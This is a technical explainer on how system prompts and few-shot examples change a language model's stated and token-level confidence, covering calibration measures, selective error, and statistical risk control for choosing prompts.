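# Controlling a deployed language model's uncertainty through system prompts and few-shot examples

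## System prompts, few-shot examples and a model's uncertainty

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the network's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A company that builds a service on someone else's model usually cannot change the weights, but it chooses the text that comes before each user's query. This text commonly has two parts. The system prompt gives standing instructions, such as to act as a bank's support assistant and to admit when an answer is unknown. Few-shot examples are worked questions and answers that show the model how to do the task.

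System prompts and few-shot examples both change how uncertain a model appears to be. Given the same question, the same model may answer without qualification under one prompt, add that it is 60% sure under another, and decline to answer under a third. Whoever runs the service therefore has some control over the model's uncertainty without retraining it. But a prompt can change how the model expresses doubt without changing which answers are wrong.

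### How earlier text changes later text

A language model receives a whole chat as a single string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes how the software joins a list of messages labelled system, user or assistant into one token sequence, with special tokens marking where each message starts. Few-shot examples go into the same string, either inside the system prompt or as invented earlier turns of the conversation.

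The model assigns each token $w_t$ a probability $P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$, conditional on all the tokens before it. Since the system prompt comes first, every probability in the answer is conditional on it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives most of its probability to "Canberra" and some to "Sydney". Placing three hard questions before this query, each answered with "I don't know", leaves the weights unchanged but makes the opening words of that reply more probable, because a text that has followed a pattern three times is likely to follow it again.

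Inside the network, attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what this amounts to. Let $a$ be an attention layer's output for the query alone, $\delta$ the amount by which the prompt shifts that output, and $W$ the weights that receive it. With the prompt in place, the next step computes $W(a+\delta)$. Leaving the prompt out gives the same result if one replaces $W$ by $W + \Delta W$, where

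$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

The computer never carries out this replacement, but the two computations have identical outputs, which explains why a prompt can have some of the same effects as retraining. Retraining makes one fixed edit, whereas $\Delta W$ depends on the query, so one system prompt amounts to a different small edit for every question. Because the equation holds for any prompt, it doesn't help predict which sentence would make a model more cautious. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) called prompting "an experimental and poorly understood area", and operators still have to find out by testing which sentences work.

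### Four signs of uncertainty

The most direct measure to observe in testing is token confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. If the answer is one token, such as "Yes", this is that token's probability. For an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, $(\ell_1 \ell_2 \cdots \ell_m)^{1/m}$, so that two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. The measure needs no extra call to the model, but it depends on wording, so equally correct answers such as "Kigali" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" can have different probabilities. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), such likelihoods also vary with the length of the answer and with how the software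 picks tokens. Many commercial services do not provide token probabilities. For example, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could not obtain them for two of the three models in their main comparison.

An operator can get a stated confidence from any model by asking for it. The model writes the probability that its answer is right, either as a number or as a phrase from a fixed list. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a tenth of the probability scale. Phrases are hard to interpret without such a key. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. It also matters when the model states its confidence, at least for models that reason at length before they answer. In *CALIBER*,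 Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out that a number written before the reasoning is an estimate of the chance of solving the question at all, while a number written afterwards is an estimate of the chance that this particular answer is right.

A model's stated confidence is generated text rather than a measurement of its internal state, and the prompt shapes it as it shapes the rest of the output. Without correction, stated confidence tends to be too high. In tests of five commercial models, Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors (gaps between confidence and accuracy) of up to 44%.

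An operator can also ask the model the same question several times, with random token sampling turned on, and count how often the answers agree. If the most frequent answer appears $f$ times in $n$ samples, the confidence is $f/n$. For example, if seven of ten answers are "Canberra", the confidence is 0.7. This works without access to token probabilities, but the cost grows with $n$. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) put the extra cost of methods that generate repeatedly at 2 to 20 times the cost of an ordinary reply, or more. They also note that the method assumes varied answers signal a poor one. This assumption fails for a request to tell a joke, where variety is desirable. Agreement also doesn't rule out a mistake that the model makes every time.

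The last sign is abstention, where the model declines to answer. Chat models rarely do this by default. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from snippets. 67% of its answers were wrong, 7.5% of its responses contained a hedge, and it never declined. But a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, with an instruction to abstain when the probability of being correct was below 75%. The models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. When forced to answer every question, these models got 35–61% right, so at 91% abstention they must have declined many questions they could answer.

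### Measuring whether confidence tracks accuracy

Take $n$ answers, and let $p_i$ be the confidence attached to answer $i$ and $c_i$ the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated if, for every value $q$,

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p = q) = q,$$

so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If accuracy falls short of confidence the model is overconfident, and if accuracy exceeds confidence it is underconfident. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that one model can be both, at different points of the scale.

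The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

ECE depends somewhat on the number of groups. Using few groups lets opposite errors cancel within a group, while using many leaves some groups with too few answers to give a stable accuracy. ECE can also get worse while accuracy improves. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the open model LLaMA-30B on sentiment classification. Adding one worked example raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.930 but also raised ECE, computed from token confidence, from 0.083 to 0.163.

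The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is appealing because a model can't improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$. Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

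Neither calibration nor ECE concerns the ordering of answers, that is, whether right ones tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $C^+$ and $C^-$. Then, in the form that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C^+ = C^-).$$

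An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all doesn't change it.

When the model may abstain, two more quantities matter. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ and 0 if it declines. Then

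$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\sum_i s_i(1-c_i)}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. (In work on prediction intervals, "coverage" instead means the share of intervals that contain the true value.) The two have to be read together. On questions about obscure facts, Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 97% of questions with a selective error of 53%. When it was told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, its selective error fell to 22%, but its coverage fell to 29%. The researchers then made the model guess at every question it had declined. Based on those guesses, the instruction had suppressed more than half of the answers the model would have got right.

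### One hundred questions under three prompts

An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. A model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The operator tries three prompts that change only the model's stated confidence.

| Prompt | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 on all 100 | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.70 on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
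| C | 0.9 on 60 (54 right), 0.4 on 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Under prompt A, every answer has a confidence of 0.95 and accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is $0.95 - 0.70 = 0.25$. The Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.05^2 + 0.3 \times 0.95^2 = 0.2725$. The AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

Prompt B might consist of prompt A plus a remark that the model is right about 70% of the time on this kind of question. The calibration error falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.21. A user now knows to expect three wrong answers in ten, which is useful, but every answer has the same number beside it, so the user can't tell any better than before which three to distrust. Finlay and colleagues warn that this is a general problem with ECE, because a model that always states its average accuracy can look well calibrated while giving no information about individual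 answers.

Only prompt C produces confidence levels that help tell right answers from wrong ones. There are $70 \times 30 = 2{,}100$ ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in $54 \times 24 = 1{,}296$ of them, and the two are tied in $54 \times 6 + 16 \times 24 = 708$. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is $(1{,}296 + 354)/2{,}100 \approx 0.79$. The Brier score also improves. Stating the average for every question would score 0.21. Prompt A adds a penalty of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ for being off the average, and prompt C lowers the score by 0.06 by telling easier questions from harder ones.

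The difference matters in practice when the operator withholds answers with confidence below 0.5. Under prompt C, coverage is 60% and selective error falls from 30% to 10%, but 16 right answers are withheld along with 24 wrong ones. Under prompts A and B, no threshold helps, because any threshold keeps all the answers or none.

The opposite failure also occurs, in which a model's confidence ranks its answers well but doesn't match its accuracy. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested several models on examination questions and case descriptions. Microsoft-Decision-1 separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.811, but was highly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331. This fault is easier to manage, since an operator who has some scored answers can move the threshold to where errors become less frequent. A threshold chosen without that check can work badly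 even when ECE is small. GPT-6 Luna had an ECE of 0.049 on the Spanish version of the examination and 0.062 on the English one, but its confidence was lower than its accuracy. A rule that set aside answers with confidence below 0.90 flagged 37 Spanish answers, of which three were wrong, and 45 English answers, of which four were wrong.

### Two senses of control

Yang and colleagues end their chapter on uncertainty by asking for methods to choose system prompts and few-shot examples "that reduce and control uncertainty in the wild", ideally with rigorous statistical backing. This covers two goals. The first is to change the uncertainty the model expresses, by making it state lower confidence, hedge more or decline more often, preferably where it is likely to be wrong. The second is to bound the risk of deployment, by proving that under a given prompt a measure of harm such as the rate of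 wrong or toxic answers will very probably stay below a limit.

Success at limiting errors is little evidence of good calibration, and vice versa. All three prompts in the example have an error rate of 30% if the model answers everything, so a proof that errors stay below 35% would apply equally to prompt A, which produces a stated confidence of 0.95 on every answer, and to prompt C. Perfect calibration doesn't limit errors either, since a model that states 0.2 on every answer and is right a fifth of the time has an ECE of zero.

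The guarantees in the literature mostly concern risk. Prompt Risk Control, the framework of Zollo and colleagues, takes candidate prompts and returns those whose risk it can bound. In their illustration, a company combines five system prompts with five worked examples into 25 candidates and wants a limit on the toxicity of replies. The calculation doesn't use the model's confidence. An operator who wants a guarantee about confidence has to include it in the score that the guarantee limits.

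## Deciding what to measure and what to guarantee

To compare prompts, an operator must decide how to read the model's confidence, how to turn each response into a loss (a score where lower is better), and how to summarise the losses over all queries as a risk. Any of these decisions can change which prompt looks best, even if the model's answers stay the same.

### Reading the confidence

Token confidence is a probability given the text before the answer, so the same answer can have different token confidences after different prompts. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how large the difference is for five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short-answer questions (20 pairings of model and question set). A single prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then placed the same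 guess after different texts and measured its token confidence each time, keeping the stated confidence and the verdict (right or wrong) fixed.

The main comparison was between the bare question, followed by "Answer:", and the full prompt that had produced the guess. After the bare question, the ECEs of token confidence and stated confidence differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the full prompt changed that gap by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. In 8 of the 20 pairings, the switch reversed which signal was better calibrated.

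| Confidence | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Token confidence has nearly the same ECE after the bare question as after the full prompt, but the errors run in opposite directions. After the bare question, it averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings. After the full prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. The full prompt also changed how token confidence ranked the answers, raising AUROC in every pairing, so the difference is harder to correct than a uniform shift. An operator who measured token confidence after the bare question would conclude that stated confidence is better at identifying errors, while one who measured it after the full prompt would conclude that token confidence is better.

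Kim and Kang also added the parts of the full prompt one at a time. An instruction to give only a short guess changed the ranking most, though it doesn't mention confidence. It raised mean token confidence from 0.229 to 0.582 and AUROC from 0.611 to 0.719. Asking for a probability as well raised the mean from 0.663 to 0.732 and left AUROC at about 0.76. This is likely because a bare question allows many forms of reply, so a two-word answer has to share the probability with full sentences that mean the same thing. So a system prompt with the line "reply with the answer only" can raise token confidence a great deal without changing any answers.

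The effect also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering, so the size of the effect in those cases is unknown.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave 11 models the same questions under ten rewordings of the instruction and compared ten ways of estimating confidence. For each question, they took the standard deviation of the confidence across the prompts that led to equivalent answers. On one set of science questions, this averaged 0.06 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.01 for stated confidence. On a set about less well-known facts, the averages were 0.05 and 0.02. But their rewordings all made the same request, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and every version required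 a concise reply. The two results are compatible if synonyms matter little and a change in what the prompt requests, which is how candidate system prompts usually differ, matters a lot.

Low variation isn't good in itself, because a model that always stated the same confidence would have none. Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence changed when the meaning did. Stated confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones, by only 0.03 on the science questions and by 0.07 on the less well-known facts. Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and similarly found that models stated only 0.056 more confidence in the reference answer than in another model's plausible wrong answer. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's preferred form raised stated confidence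 by 0.114, about twice that difference.

These results suggest that stated confidence depends more on the question than on the answer. The usual measures don't always reveal this. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built an estimator that based its confidence on how hard each question was and ignored the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimator would work well enough for deciding which questions to pass to a human, but would be useless for choosing among several answers to one question.

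Evaluators should therefore fix the reading protocol before comparing prompts. The protocol specifies which signal to use, what full text precedes the answer, how to combine the probabilities of several tokens, and what counts as a right answer. The last is easy to overlook. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contained it or were part of it, measured accuracy fell from 0.493 to 0.387 across 15 pairings. When only the question preceded the answer, this change moved the ECE gap by 0.181. Replacing the standard ten-group ECE with other estimators moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average, so the choice of groups matters less.

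It is sensible to read token confidence under each candidate's own prompt, since the deployed service will compute it there. The operator then has to set a separate threshold for every candidate. Kim and Kang fitted a correction that mapped token confidence to observed accuracy after one text, then applied it after another. The Brier score was 0.124 to 0.149 worse than with the same kind of correction fitted after the second text. An operator with access to token probabilities can repeat their experiment on a small scale, scoring one fixed set of answers under two candidates' prompts to see how much of the difference between the candidates comes from the reading alone.

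### Choosing the loss

The standard procedures for proving a limit on the mean need one number per query, calculated from that query's response alone. The Brier loss, $(p-c)^2$, whose mean is the Brier score, meets this requirement. But its size depends on accuracy as well as calibration, which makes a limit hard to interpret. A model that states 0.5 on every answer has a loss of 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so a limit of 0.25 guarantees nothing about its answers. A limit of 0.15 would exclude the perfectly calibrated prompt B from the earlier example, which scores 0.21. The Brier loss also has no natural value for an abstention, and setting it to zero would give a perfect score to a prompt that declines every query.

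A simpler loss counts only confident mistakes. It is 1 if the answer is wrong and has a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the share of all queries on which a user receives a wrong answer presented as near-certain. This suits a service whose users check doubtful answers but act directly on confident ones. But a prompt can satisfy any limit on this mean by keeping the model's stated confidence below 0.9, even if the model makes just as many mistakes.

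The cutoff of 0.9 is also arbitrary, since users differ in how much risk they accept. *BAS* (2026), a proposed measure for stated confidence, averages over cutoffs instead. For each level of risk, it scores a rule that accepts the answer if confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains, then combines the scores. As with the Brier score, honest confidence gives the best expected result. The measure is a good choice for an operator who doesn't know how users will act on the confidence numbers, though the average is harder to explain to users than a count of confident mistakes.

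Many operators would rather limit selective error, the error rate among answered questions. This is a ratio of two averages, and the denominator changes with the prompt, so it is not the mean of a loss as it stands. A small change makes it one. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable selective error, and define

$$L = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the model answers correctly,} \\ \alpha & \text{if it declines,} \\ 1 & \text{if it answers wrongly.} \end{cases}$$

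Let $\kappa$ be the probability that the model answers (its coverage) and $e$ the probability that it answers and is wrong, so that selective error is $e/\kappa$. The mean loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = e + \alpha(1-\kappa).$$

The condition $\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha$ is therefore $e + \alpha - \alpha\kappa \le \alpha$, which simplifies to $e \le \alpha\kappa$. If the model answers at least sometimes, dividing by $\kappa$ gives $e/\kappa \le \alpha$. These steps are reversible, so the mean loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when selective error is at most $\alpha$. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same condition in a different form. It subtracts $\alpha$ times an indicator for answering from an indicator for answering wrongly, and requires the mean of this difference, which equals $L - \alpha$, to be zero or less.

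For example, suppose the limit is 25%. In Zong and colleagues' results for GPT-5 mini, the mean loss without the instruction to admit uncertainty is $0.97 \times 0.53 + 0.25 \times 0.03 \approx 0.52$, far above the limit. The instruction lowered coverage to 29% and selective error to 22%, which gives a mean loss of $0.29 \times 0.22 + 0.25 \times 0.71 \approx 0.241$, just below the limit.

The second result passes by only 0.009, although selective error is three percentage points below the limit. The reason is that

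$$\alpha - \mathbb{E}[L] = \kappa\,(\alpha - e/\kappa),$$

so low coverage shrinks the margin, and a smaller margin takes more validation queries to prove. At the extreme, a prompt that declines everything has a mean loss of exactly $\alpha$ and technically meets the limit. An operator who uses this loss should set a minimum coverage as well.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead discards the abstentions and bounds the error rate on the remaining answers. This can require fewer validation queries when coverage is low. With Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound on a mean, the three-valued loss needs $1/\kappa$ times as many queries, or about three and a half times as many at 29% coverage. Sharper bounds reduce the difference. The three-valued loss has the advantage of working with any procedure for the mean of a bounded loss, without modification.

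The two papers also guarantee different things. In *COIN*, the limit on selective error holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the validation set, so the operator can be confident in the particular rule they get. In *LEC*, the limit holds on average over validation sets and new queries together. This weaker guarantee let the system accept 9% more correct answers in a test on trivia questions, but an unlucky validation set can produce a rule whose error rate is above the limit. An operator who deploys one prompt for months has good reason to prefer *COIN*'s guarantee.

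The terminology is confusing. *COIN* calls selective error the "false discovery rate", a term that elsewhere means the expected share of errors in a selected batch. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes both from guarantees for prediction sets, which limit how often a set of candidate answers misses the right one. It also points out that ranking answers well by how likely they are to be wrong doesn't certify the error rate of the selected answers. Selective error therefore needs its own test, even when AUROC is high.

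The same derivation can produce a guarantee about confidence. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more count as "answered" and everything else counts as "declined", a mean loss of at most $\alpha$ means that at most a share $\alpha$ of the confident answers are wrong. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the model is right at least 90% of the time when it claims to be at least 90% sure. The three prompts from the earlier example compare as follows.

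| Prompt | Brier loss | Wrong at 0.9 or more, as a share of all queries | Wrong among answers at 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.95 on everything | 0.2725 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B: 0.70 on everything | 0.21 | 0 | no such answers |
| C: 0.9 on 60, 0.4 on 40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Prompt B produces the fewest confident mistakes, but only because it never expresses high confidence. It passes trivially by the last column, just as a prompt that declines everything would. Requiring a minimum share of confident answers would exclude it.

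All of these losses depend on a verdict about each answer. If another language model judges the answers, its mistakes affect the loss, and correcting for them requires some human labels.

### Why calibration error is hard to guarantee

An operator who wants to limit ECE directly faces an obstacle because ECE isn't an average of losses on individual answers. For example, if two answers each have a confidence of 0.5 and one is right and the other wrong, each confidence differs from its outcome by 0.5, yet together the answers are perfectly calibrated. ECE averages the gap $p - c$ between confidence and correctness within each group of answers, and only then takes the absolute value. Without the absolute value, $p - c$ would be an ordinary loss whose mean is the overall overconfidence, but underconfidence on easy questions could then cancel overconfidence on hard ones.

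Taking absolute values also makes the estimate too high. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, explain that random variation in a group's measured accuracy usually adds to the gap, whether it raises or lowers that accuracy. If a model states 0.7 on a group of 100 answers and its true accuracy is exactly 0.7, the measured gap will still average about 0.037. A prompt can therefore appear worse calibrated than another because the operator tested it on fewer questions.

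To guarantee calibration in every group, one has to bound all the groups at once. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured accuracy of a single group is likely to be from the true one. To cover $B$ groups, one divides the failure probability $\delta$ among them. If each group contains $m$ answers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every measured accuracy is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\delta)}{2m}}$$

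of the truth. With 10 groups and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.17 for 100 answers per group and 0.055 for 1,000. So after scoring 1,000 answers in total, an operator could not rule out that a group with a measured accuracy of 90% really has an accuracy of 73%. The same 1,000 answers would bound the mean of an ordinary loss to within 0.039. Matching that precision for each of the ten groups would take about 20,000 answers.

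This calculation is somewhat too strict for ECE, which averages the gaps and so doesn't require every group to be accurate at once. Gupta and Ramdas studied a correction that sorts answers by confidence into groups of equal size and replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its group. They proved that the ECE after this correction is on average at most about $\sqrt{B/2n}$ for $B$ groups and $n$ scored answers, which is 0.07 with 10 groups and 1,000 answers. The bound applies to the corrected confidences, not to the ones the model produced.

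Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) proved in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that, without assumptions about the data, no procedure can guarantee a low ECE for a score that varies continuously, as token confidence does. Such a guarantee is possible only when confidence takes a limited number of values. An example from the paper, adapted to a language model, shows how grouping answers can hide errors in confidence. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions, and has a confidence of 0.749 on every right answer and 0.751 on every wrong one. An ECE with ten groups puts all the answers together and is almost zero. Calculated separately for each confidence value, the ECE is about 0.376, because accuracy is 100% at 0.749 and zero at 0.751. Using narrower groups doesn't solve the problem, because each would soon contain only one or two answers.

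This is a reason to use stated confidence from a short fixed list. If the prompt allows only ten values or phrases, each forms its own group, so overconfidence at one value can't offset underconfidence at another within the same group. The correction Gupta and Ramdas studied has the same effect on token confidence, because it leaves only as many values as there are groups. They calculated that 2,900 scored answers are enough to bring the confidence for each of ten groups within 0.1 of that group's true accuracy, with 90% probability.

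Another option is to use a different measure, such as the Cutoff Calibration Error that Rossellini and colleagues propose. For each interval of confidence, one sums outcome minus confidence over the answers that fall inside it and divides by the total number of answers. The error is the largest absolute value of this result over all intervals. It can be estimated even when confidence is continuous, and a low value means that users who act above some confidence cutoff could not do much better by choosing another. However, the general bound on the estimation error is $(20 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)})/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of scored answers. With $\delta = 0.05$, reducing the bound to 0.05 takes about 200,000 scored answers, which few operators have.

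*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a calibration measure with a guarantee for arbitrary decision rules, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another that can be estimated reliably from a finite sample. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides an interval for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence.

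For most operators, an ordinary loss is more practical. The Brier score also gives a rough limit on ECE. Its mean is the average squared calibration gap plus a term that can't be negative, so ECE is at most the square root of the mean Brier score. Proving that the mean Brier score is at most 0.15 therefore limits ECE to about 0.39, which is a loose bound. The error rate among confident answers is a more useful target, because miscalibration does the most harm when confidence is high.

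### Choosing the risk

A loss describes one response, and a risk describes the whole distribution of losses. Zollo and colleagues argue that operators usually look only at the average, which can hide very bad results for some users. They show how to bound several other risks. The differences are clearest with a loss that takes many values, such as the share of important points missing from a summary. Suppose three prompts produce these losses on ten queries:

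- Prompt D: 0.2 on all ten.
- Prompt E: 0.1 on eight, 0.3 on one and 0.9 on one.
- Prompt F: 0.8 on all ten.

The mean is 0.2 for D and E and 0.8 for F. It protects users as a group and suits harms that add up, such as the work of correcting mistakes. It doesn't distinguish D from E, although one user of E received a nearly useless summary.

Value at risk (VaR) at level $\beta$ is the smallest loss that at least a share $\beta$ of queries stay at or below. In symbols, if $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the loss,

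$$\text{VaR}_\beta = \inf\{\ell : F(\ell) \ge \beta\}.$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, VaR is 0.2 for D and 0.3 for E, since nine of E's ten losses are 0.3 or less. A limit on VaR caps the losses on all queries except the worst tenth, so E's VaR would still be 0.3 if its largest loss were 1.0.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst share $1-\beta$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 \text{VaR}_u\,du.$$

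At $\beta = 0.9$ it is 0.2 for D and 0.9 for E. This is the measure for protecting the people who get the worst responses, for example in medicine or law. But it depends on a small part of the data. With 500 validation queries, the worst tenth contains only 50.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly the losses fall. It is the average absolute difference between two randomly chosen losses, divided by twice the mean. D has a Gini coefficient of 0 and E has one of 0.43. F also has a coefficient of 0, because its losses are equally bad for everyone. A limit on the Gini coefficient should therefore come with a limit on the mean. The Gini limit protects users from being served much worse than others, and the operator can apply it without knowing anyone's sex, race or income. An operator who has such data can instead limit the difference between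 groups, for instance in their median loss.

In practice, these risks can lead to different prompts. Zollo and colleagues tested 20 system prompts for a chatbot built on Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, with 3,500 validation queries. They required a 95% probability that at least 92.5% of replies would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less, which is a limit on VaR. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness was an instruction to be accurate, wise and friendly, but its replies to new queries exceeded the limit. The reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity explained how to sabotage a roller coaster. The most helpful prompt that met the limit was a similarly benign instruction to be positive, knowledgeable and kind, and with it the model refused the same request.

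Another experiment used a 40-billion-parameter model to summarise patients' medical questions and limited the Gini coefficient of the losses to 0.33. The prompt chosen under this limit spread its losses more evenly, but its summaries were somewhat worse on average than those of the best prompt without the limit. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the service.

The choice of risk also matters for confidence. Applying all four risks to the Brier losses of prompts A, B and C, with $\beta = 0.9$, gives the following values.

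| Prompt | Mean | VaR | CVaR | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Prompt C has the lowest mean and VaR, but prompt B has the lowest CVaR and Gini coefficient. C expresses 90% confidence in six wrong answers, each with a loss of 0.81, whereas B never expresses more than 70% confidence. Limiting the worst Brier losses therefore favours a prompt that always sounds moderately unsure over one whose confidence is informative.

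VaR, CVaR and the Gini coefficient are of little use when the loss can only be 0 or 1. The 90% VaR is 0 for error rates up to 10% and 1 above that. The 90% CVaR is ten times the error rate, capped at 1, so it adds no information to the mean. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus the error rate, so cutting errors from 20% to 5% raises it from 0.80 to 0.95, and an upper limit on it would favour the less accurate prompt. The derivation of the loss for selective error works only for the mean, so these measures can't be used with that loss either.

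It also matters whether "the worst tenth" refers to queries or to users. If a few users send most of the difficult queries, a limit on the worst tenth of queries may leave them with consistently poor service. To protect users, an operator has to average each user's losses first, then apply the risk measure to those averages. This leaves far fewer independent data points. For example, 5,000 queries from 200 users count as 200 data points.

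## Wording that raises or lowers stated confidence

The simplest way to change a model's stated confidence is to ask for higher or lower numbers. Asking for lower numbers works well, but it tends to reduce stated confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Some common instructions that don't mention confidence, such as "be brief" or "always give an answer", can also make a model sound sure when it should express doubt.

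### Asking for caution

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses five versions of a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The "vanilla" version explains only that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true. The "cautious" version adds that the model is making important decisions and should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence. The "very cautious" version also tells the model to give low confidence on almost all answers. The "confident" version mirrors the cautious one by warning against giving a right answer with low confidence, and the "very confident" version also tells the model to give high confidence on almost all answers.

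They tested the prompts on seven question sets, ranging from arithmetic and object counting to law and business ethics. For GPT-3.5 without step-by-step reasoning, mean confidence changed as follows relative to the vanilla prompt.

| Prompt | Average change (percentage points) | Range over the seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | −19.7 | −26.0 to −14.7 |
| Cautious | −0.8 | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Confident | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
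| Very confident | +1.9 | −0.7 to +5.4 |

Only the explicit request for low numbers had a large effect. The reminder about important decisions did almost nothing, and the "confident" prompt slightly lowered confidence on all seven sets. The "very confident" prompt probably had little room to raise confidence, since GPT-3.5 already gave very high numbers. On the counting questions, the vanilla prompt produced 100% confidence in answers that were right only half the time.

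A little algebra shows when lower numbers help. Let $g$ be the model's mean confidence minus its accuracy, and suppose a cautious prompt subtracts the same amount $k$ from every confidence. The Brier score becomes

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{new}} = \text{Brier}_{\text{old}} - 2kg + k^2,$$

which is an improvement only if $g > k/2$. A cut of 20 points therefore helps only a model that is overconfident by more than 10 points. With step-by-step reasoning, LLaMA 3 got 94.9% of the arithmetic questions right, so it could have been overconfident by at most 5.1 points, and such a cut would have made its score worse. The AUROC stays the same in every case.

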